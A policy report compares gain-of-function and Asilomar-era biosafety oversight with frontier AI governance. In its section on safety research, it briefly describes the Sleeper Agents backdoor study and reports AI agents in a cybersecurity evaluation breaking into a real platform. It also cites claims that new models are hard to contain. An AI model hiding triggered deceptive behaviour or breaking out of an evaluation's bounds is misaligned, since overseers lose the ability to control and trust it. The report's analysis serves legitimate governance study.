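Oversight rules can define what they cover with a list or a test of capability. A list is easy to apply but quickly goes out of date. The 2014 US rules missed any research not on their list, and the 2017 framework replaced the list with a test so vague that almost no research met it. Like a list, California's threshold of 10^26 training operations is easy to apply, but it is only a rough guide to what a model can do. A capability test targets the danger directly, though the US record suggests that it needs a written standard before anyone relies on it.

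*Self-review or independent review.* The policies of 2014, 2024 and 2026 gave the first judgement to researchers or their institutions, and the 2017 framework gave it to the agency considering funding the work, so none began with an independent reviewer. Some reliance on researchers is unavoidable because they know the work best. But later reviewers see only what earlier ones send them, which is why the HHS group received only three cases. AI developers likewise run most of the tests on their own models, and an outside reviewer who sees only the results a company chooses to share is in much the same position as the HHS group. The random audits in the 2026 policy are a cheap partial remedy, and AI regulators could copy them by retesting a sample of the models that developers declare safe.

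The difference between conditions on funding and laws that bind everyone matters most for AI. NIH can impose rules on a university because the university needs its money, whereas frontier AI companies largely fund themselves. The 2026 policy extends funding conditions about as far as they can go. An institution that takes any federal life-sciences money must also screen its privately funded research and report dangerous projects every year. Laboratories that take none are only "strongly encouraged" to do the same, with a warning that refusal may affect future grants and contracts. The drafters acknowledge that stopping all such research would require new legislation. Lingenfelter (2026), in *One Risk Architecture, Not One Giant Rulebook*, asks whether comparable biological risks receive comparable oversight wherever they arise, and under a funding rule they do not.

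A government could try the same approach with AI by writing safety conditions into its contracts with developers. That would bind companies that want the government as a customer, but a company with enough private business could decline the contracts. Laws such as California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act avoid this problem by applying to private developers directly. On this point AI governance is already ahead of American gain-of-function policy, and copying the funding model would weaken it. The Federal Select Agent Program is a better biological precedent because it binds private laboratories, though it covers only listed pathogens and toxins.

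Neither lever has much reach outside the United States. GAO's *Biosafety and Biosecurity* compares the written rules of the G20 members and finds that few have anything like the extra US precautions for high-risk research. It does not examine how well any country enforces its rules.

The 2026 policy's ban does not cover purely computational research, even when it designs new biological agents, unless an entity of concern takes part. The ban applies once someone proposes to make the result in a laboratory. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that a group of officials will monitor AI developments instead. That is defensible for a policy about laboratories, but it leaves AI models themselves to some other set of rules.

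### What AI governance has borrowed

The best-known borrowing is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, which set out AI Safety Levels loosely modelled on biosafety levels. The policy required stronger protection against theft and misuse for more capable models, and Anthropic promised to pause if its safeguards did not keep up with its models' capabilities. In May 2025 it applied the third level to its Claude Opus 4 model as a precaution, because tests could not rule out that the model needed that level of protection.

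Laboratories usually know which organism they hold and roughly what it does, while an AI developer has to discover what its model can do, and may discover it late. Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in February 2026. The new version keeps the principle that safeguards should grow with capability, but it drops the promise to pause unilaterally and relies more on regular risk reports. Biosafety levels are not law either. The standard American manual is advisory, and much of its practical force comes from funders who require laboratories to follow such precautions. Anthropic based its own levels on biosafety levels, but no outside body of this kind required it to follow them, so it could change its own obligations.

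Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2024), in *Dual use concerns of generative AI and large language models*, argue that the criteria for dual-use research of concern (DURC) can be redefined for language models. They accept that DURC has had drawbacks in biology, but value it partly for its political role in raising public awareness of what the technology can do. Applying the criteria this way is difficult because DURC reviewers judge projects with stated aims, and a general-purpose model has no single aim.

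Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2025) deal with this in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* by turning the DURC categories of experiment into "capabilities of concern". They want developers to test models before release for the capabilities that could contribute to a pandemic. They advise against building the tests around lists of pathogens, which seems right because a model that has learned general principles may apply them to organisms that nobody thought to list. Their proposal covers AI trained on biological data, so it offers less guidance on fraud, hacking or loss of control than on updating biosecurity rules for AI tools.

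Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) apply the idea of graded precautions to the data used to train biological models. Most data would stay open, and controls would tighten for the small share most likely to give a model dangerous abilities. These controls can work before anyone has trained a model, while the data can still be withheld. They are much less promising for limiting hacking or persuasion abilities, because the relevant material is spread across ordinary software and text.

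### One model under two kinds of review

A private company might train a general-purpose model on text from the Internet and sell it to offices. Reviewers with a list of 15 pathogens would ask whether the company had used specialist data on any of them or marketed the model for work on them. If it had done neither, the model would pass quickly. But a small program that predicts demand for a vaccine against a listed disease would go to a committee.

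Reviewers who test capability would ask what people can do with Heron that they could not do before. Suppose they recruit 80 volunteers with no scientific training, set them harmless planning problems that call on similar skills, and let half of them use Heron while the others use only a search engine. They decide beforehand that Heron needs stronger safeguards if it raises the success rate by 15 percentage points or more. The results are:

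- without Heron, 8 of 40 people succeed, or 20 per cent;
- with Heron, 18 of 40 succeed, or 45 per cent;
- the difference is 25 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 5 to 45.

Heron appears to be over the limit, but the true effect could be below it. With 400 volunteers and the same success rates, the interval would shrink to about 16 to 34 points and Heron would clearly need the safeguards, but the larger trial would cost more and delay the release. A rule based on capability therefore has to specify what happens while the result is uncertain. Anthropic chose the cautious option with Claude Opus 4, but a competitor under commercial pressure might not, which is an argument for having a regulator make that choice in advance.

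### Safety research that creates the danger

Gain-of-function researchers often defend their work as a way to anticipate pandemics, but critics answer that it could start one. AI safety researchers face a similar problem, because to find out whether a model can do something dangerous, they often have to get the model to do it. In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a real platform for sharing AI models. The incident resembles a laboratory leak, though that comparison is this report's own inference and is not based on published work.

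AI safety research resembles gain-of-function research to varying degrees. Testing a finished model mostly measures abilities it would have whether or not anyone tested it, which is more like studying a virus found in nature. But evaluators sometimes remove a model's safeguards or train it further to see how dangerous it could become, which produces a more dangerous model. Some researchers create a harmful trait on purpose. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to behave well until a particular cue appeared in the prompt, and found that standard safety training often failed to remove the hidden behaviour. Developers could hardly have learned this as clearly by waiting for a model to deceive them in use.

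Two procedures in the 2026 policy would suit such work: a written plan for limiting the risk before the research begins, and a duty to stop and report within 24 hours if something unexpected happens. For AI, the plan would cover what the model can connect to, who can copy its weights and who can shut it down. The policy's outright ban would work badly for AI, because a company that gives up a capability evaluation may still release the model, whereas a biologist who gives up a gain-of-function experiment does not create the dangerous organism.

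## Evidence from participants and historians: the 1975 Asilomar conference

### The moratorium and the meeting

In the summer of 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford University, told a class that she planned to put genes from a tumour virus into a bacterium that commonly lives in the human gut. Her teacher, Robert Pollack, feared that this could spread cancer and telephoned Berg to object. Berg initially saw no real danger, but he consulted colleagues and put the work on hold. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) reports that Mertz also had doubts about genetic engineering and told Berg that she would not continue the work.

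By 1973 other researchers had found a much easier way to join DNA from different organisms, and the National Academy of Sciences asked Berg to chair a committee on the risks. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, published in July 1974, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone two types of experiment, one involving antibiotic resistance or toxins and the other DNA from animal viruses. The eleven signatories acknowledged that they had few data and were judging a potential risk. They also asked NIH to set up an advisory committee and called for an international meeting early the next year.

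*The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) reports that they kept their request for a moratorium narrow, partly to make other scientists more likely to accept it. Katja Grace wrote the study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI risk, and interviewed both Berg and his fellow organiser David Baltimore. She found that scientists universally observed the moratorium, although nobody enforced it and some thought it misguided.

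The conference opened on 24 February 1975. Its organisers expected it to end without agreement. On the last evening a law professor, Roger Dworkin, explained what might happen to scientists and universities if their experiments hurt someone. Grace reports that this frightened the audience into producing recommendations the next day. The organisers had hoped to avoid a vote, but the participants insisted on one and approved the recommendations overwhelmingly. James Watson and Stanley Cohen, who had both signed the 1974 letter, voted against.

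The central rule of the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* was that "the effectiveness of the containment should match, as closely as possible, the estimated risk". The participants described four levels of containment. The lowest required little more than laboratory coats and a ban on eating, while the highest required air locks and showers on the way out. For riskier work they also wanted biological containment, meaning bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. They deferred a few kinds of experiment for which no existing containment seemed adequate. Precautions were to be strictest at the start, and scientists would revise them as they learned more.

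### From guidelines to local law

NIH turned these recommendations into its Guidelines in the summer of 1976. They set four levels of physical containment and three of biological containment. At the middle biological level, only about one bacterium in 100 million should survive outside the laboratory, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Researchers with NIH funding had to comply, and NIH funded most of the field.

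On the evening NIH announced the Guidelines, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, opened a hearing on recombinant DNA research at Harvard and MIT. A review board then met in public twice a week through the autumn, under threat of a complete ban if it could not agree on rules. In February 1977 the city council passed an ordinance that went beyond the federal rules, after residents had called for a biohazards committee and regular laboratory inspections. The National Library of Medicine is therefore wrong that no federal, state or local proposal became law, although Congress did consider legislation and pass none. Berg thought people lost interest in a ban once they saw the commercial prospects.

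The Guidelines became looser as experiments accumulated and the feared harms did not appear. Even well-informed people disagree about how much looser they became. Berg told Grace that the rules for general recombinant DNA work no longer existed, but the Harvard geneticist George Church told her that every such experiment still needed approval. Grace concluded that by 2015 the Guidelines put few constraints on research.

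Compliance was less complete than participants remember. Baltimore told Grace that everyone in industry obeyed every recommendation of the NIH advisory committee. But in 1977, during the race to clone the insulin gene, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, used carrier DNA that NIH had not yet certified. Yi writes that they kept working with the resulting clones after discovering the breach, although they eventually destroyed the clones. The public learned of the breach through rumours and a reporter's questions.

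### Credit and blame for the narrow agenda

Berg and Baltimore both told Grace that the conference succeeded largely because they had limited it to scientific questions. Baltimore had announced at the opening session that it would not cover the genetic engineering of human beings or military uses. Berg said they excluded military uses because the participants felt they had no control over germ warfare. One working group warned about military uses anyway and recommended that a treaty ban them. The BWC, which came into force a month after the conference, covers such uses, but the Soviet Union was already violating it.

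The guest list was narrow too. Green recalls in *The Law-Science Interface in Public Policy Decisionmaking* being one of only five non-scientists invited, apart from the press. The organisers considered inviting the MIT biologist Ethan Signer, who wanted to discuss eugenics and the question of who should control research, but did not invite him.

Critics see the narrow agenda that Berg and Baltimore praised as the conference's main fault. In *CRISPR Democracy*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Sheila Jasanoff, Benjamin Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha argue that scientists reduced the subject to the risks they knew best, which left the public with nothing to do but defer to them. They quote Senator Edward Kennedy's complaint that the scientists were making public policy "in private". The participants never considered the deliberate release of modified organisms, for example, and Jasanoff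 and her colleagues regard the later fights over genetically modified crops as the public's way of reopening subjects that Asilomar had closed. Hurlbut's *Taking responsibility* (2025) adds that self-regulation may secure scientists' autonomy in the short run but has ultimately bred distrust.

The historians Marc Aidinoff and David Kaiser make a different criticism in *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. They think the usual story gives scientists too much credit, because self-policing was a small part of a longer negotiation with people outside science. Their best example is Cambridge, where the city's ordinance did not drive research away and the biotechnology industry grew into a major centre.

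The critics are right about what the organisers excluded, since the organisers say the same. The critics' claims about the consequences are harder to establish, because twenty years of commercial and political history separate the conference from the main disputes over modified crops, and a broader meeting might have failed to agree on anything. "A small part" also seems too strong, because the Guidelines bound most of the country's researchers, whereas Cambridge's rules applied only within the city.

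Cohen and Herbert Boyer signed the moratorium letter in July 1974, and in November Stanford applied for a patent on their method of making recombinant DNA. Berg knew about the application and worried that publicity would derail the safety discussions, but most people at the conference did not know about it. The application did not violate the moratorium, which covered only experiments, but it weakens the claim that the scientists had no commercial interests at stake.

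The organisers of an anniversary meeting at Asilomar in February 2025 tried to correct the exclusions of 1975. About 300 people came, including artists, social scientists and 60 younger "next-generation leaders". They discussed biological weapons and AI as well as laboratory safety. The historian Luis Campos, one of the organisers, told them that people remember 1975 in competing ways, as responsible self-government, as needless interference with science, or as a self-serving attempt to avoid regulation. *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* (Cernea Clark, 2025) reports that participants drafted statements called entreaties, which each needed at least 30 named supporters to be published, and that some participants were frustrated at not getting further. Including a wider range of people may make agreement harder, but the comparison with 1975 is loose, because in 2025 no scientists were waiting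 for permission to restart their experiments.

### Whether the precautions were needed

No recombinant DNA disaster followed the conference, as would be expected whether the precautions worked or were unnecessary. Suppose unrestricted research carried a 10 per cent chance of disaster and the precautions cut this to 2 per cent. The chance of no disaster would then be 98 per cent, compared with 100 per cent if the research had been harmless all along. These probabilities are too close for the absence of a disaster to show which case is true.

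Better evidence comes from the period after the rules loosened, when scientists made enormous numbers of recombinant organisms with fewer precautions and nothing serious happened. The weakened bacteria also turned out to be hardier than their designers had believed, so one of the main safeguards was partly defective, yet no known harm resulted. Biologists also now know that microbes in nature take up foreign DNA all the time. Together these facts suggest that the danger was small.

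The organisers did not have this evidence in 1975, and Grace found that scientists still disagree about whether they should have known better. Their caution was at least cheap. It delayed some experiments for about seven months, and it taught safe habits to biochemists who had entered the field with little training in handling microbes. (The conference statement had to tell people not to suck up samples by mouth.)

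It is much less clear that the same people would have stopped a large part of their field if the evidence had looked worse. Grace doubts it, because many of them wanted to avoid outside regulation and a significant minority thought science should never be constrained. Several participants noticed that colleagues tended to think their own experiments were safe and other people's were dangerous. Asilomar is good evidence that scientists will accept a short, narrow delay, but nobody tested whether they would accept a long, expensive one.

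### From Asilomar to AI

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, brought AI researchers and others to the same conference centre. They adopted 23 principles, each supported by at least 90 per cent of those who took part in the final survey. One was that developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. California's legislature endorsed the principles the following year. The meeting drew on the prestige of the 1975 conference, but its principles included no experiments to postpone and no precautions for particular levels of risk, the details that had made the 1975 recommendations usable.

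The institute's open letter of March 2023 was closer to the 1974 one. It called on all AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if they refused. Tens of thousands of people signed, but no leading company announced a pause. Elon Musk signed the letter and launched a competing AI company that July. The letter probably drew attention to AI risk, though ChatGPT was doing so at the same time and nobody can separate the two effects. Most of the 2023 signatories had no frontier model to stop training, unlike the members of Berg's committee, who would have done the postponed experiments themselves.

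In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", Fortune (2026) reported. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They did not offer to stop. Unlike the biologists of 1975, who restrained themselves partly to keep the government out, they want the government to be involved.

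Individual companies then showed some restraint. In August OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model over cybersecurity risks, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). By 1 September it was promising a broad release soon, with the most powerful cybersecurity abilities limited at first to trusted testers.

Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported on 24 November that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies' strongest internal models can be released safely. Some think the problem can be fixed, while others want to stop training new models entirely. Mills relied on more than two dozen unnamed sources, a substantial number that still cannot establish how common the view is. OpenAI responded that it has adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic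 said it may hold back even if that hurts the company.

One proposal in this debate is to restrict the strongest models to internal use. That resembles physical containment, but Anthropic's spokesperson pointed out that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on unreleased models, and Mills's sources say the newest models have been difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain in internal tests. A rule that matches containment to estimated risk works only if effective containment exists. The Asilomar participants deferred experiments that they had no effective way to contain.

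### The conditions compared

| Condition | Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Frontier AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of actors | A handful of laboratories | A few leading companies and their followers |
| Money at stake | Mostly public grants, with a patent application pending | Private investment and very large share offerings |
| Rivalry between states | Little in open research | Strong, especially between the United States and China |
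| Agreement on the danger | Wide among leading biologists, with prominent dissenters | Wide among company staff, with no agreed remedy |
| Observing a halt | No inspections, but scientists needed to publish | Large training runs are detectable, but companies can keep results secret |

The number of actors is probably the least important difference. The biologist Michael Imperiale said in Michigan Public's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* (2025) that very few people did recombinant DNA work in 1975, which made control possible, and that such a meeting is now hard to imagine in biology. Few companies train frontier models, so their leaders could also meet in one room. The larger obstacle is what they would have to give up. A biologist who postponed an experiment in 1974 could work on something else and still draw a salary. By contrast, Axios' *OpenAI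 gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) described OpenAI and Anthropic as preparing for potentially record-breaking share offerings, and Anthropic has since gone public.

Competition also makes restraint by a single company less useful. *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (Axios, 2026) reports that after Anthropic refused some military uses of its models early in 2026, the US Defense Department cut its use of them, and OpenAI announced its own deal within hours. Rivalry between states also discourages restraint. In the 1970s, European biologists had their own advisory committee on recombinant DNA, described in *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, and scientists in different countries had little reason to fear that a short delay would give an adversary a decisive advantage. American AI executives fear that it would give China one.

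Agreement about the danger has grown in AI. Grace wrote in 2015 that AI researchers rarely led action on AI risk, and Vermeer still found no consensus in 2024. Both observations look dated after the signatures of July 2026, at least for the leading Western companies. The signatories agree that they may need to slow down, but not on when to do so or what to stop, whereas Berg's committee could list the experiments it wanted stopped.

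Nobody checked laboratories during the 1974 moratorium, so the claim that everyone observed it rests on reputation and the absence of known breaches. The claim is more credible because biologists gained little from results they kept secret. An AI company, by contrast, can profit from a model without publishing anything about its training. Outsiders might detect a large training run from its chips and electricity use, but someone would need the right to check.

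### The rulebook

Defenders of Asilomar argue that its lasting product was the rulebook rather than the meeting, which is a good reply to many of these objections. Berg told Grace that the rulebook's designers deliberately provided for periodic review. NIH has amended the Guidelines nearly 30 times, and it could enforce them by withholding money. On this view, the scientists' voluntary restraint only had to last until a public body took over. The rulebook's openness to revision also answers part of the critics' case, because revisions can involve people and cover subjects that the original meeting left out.

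The Asilomar precedent is less help to AI companies, whose safety policies are easy to revise but have no comparable body overseeing them. The closest equivalent would be a regulator with the legal power to set precautions for frontier models and tighten or relax them as evidence came in.

NIH now proposes to replace the Guidelines. Its draft policy, published in August (NIH 2026), would cover laboratory research on all biohazards, including unmodified natural pathogens, and reduce the paperwork for low-risk work. Public comments closed on 19 October. The policy would apply to every institution that takes NIH money, even for projects that NIH does not fund. NIH asked the public how to encourage other institutions to comply voluntarily. Critics at NIH's 1976 hearing on the original Guidelines had already complained that they would not cover privately funded research, and rules tied to public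 funding would also miss almost all frontier AI.
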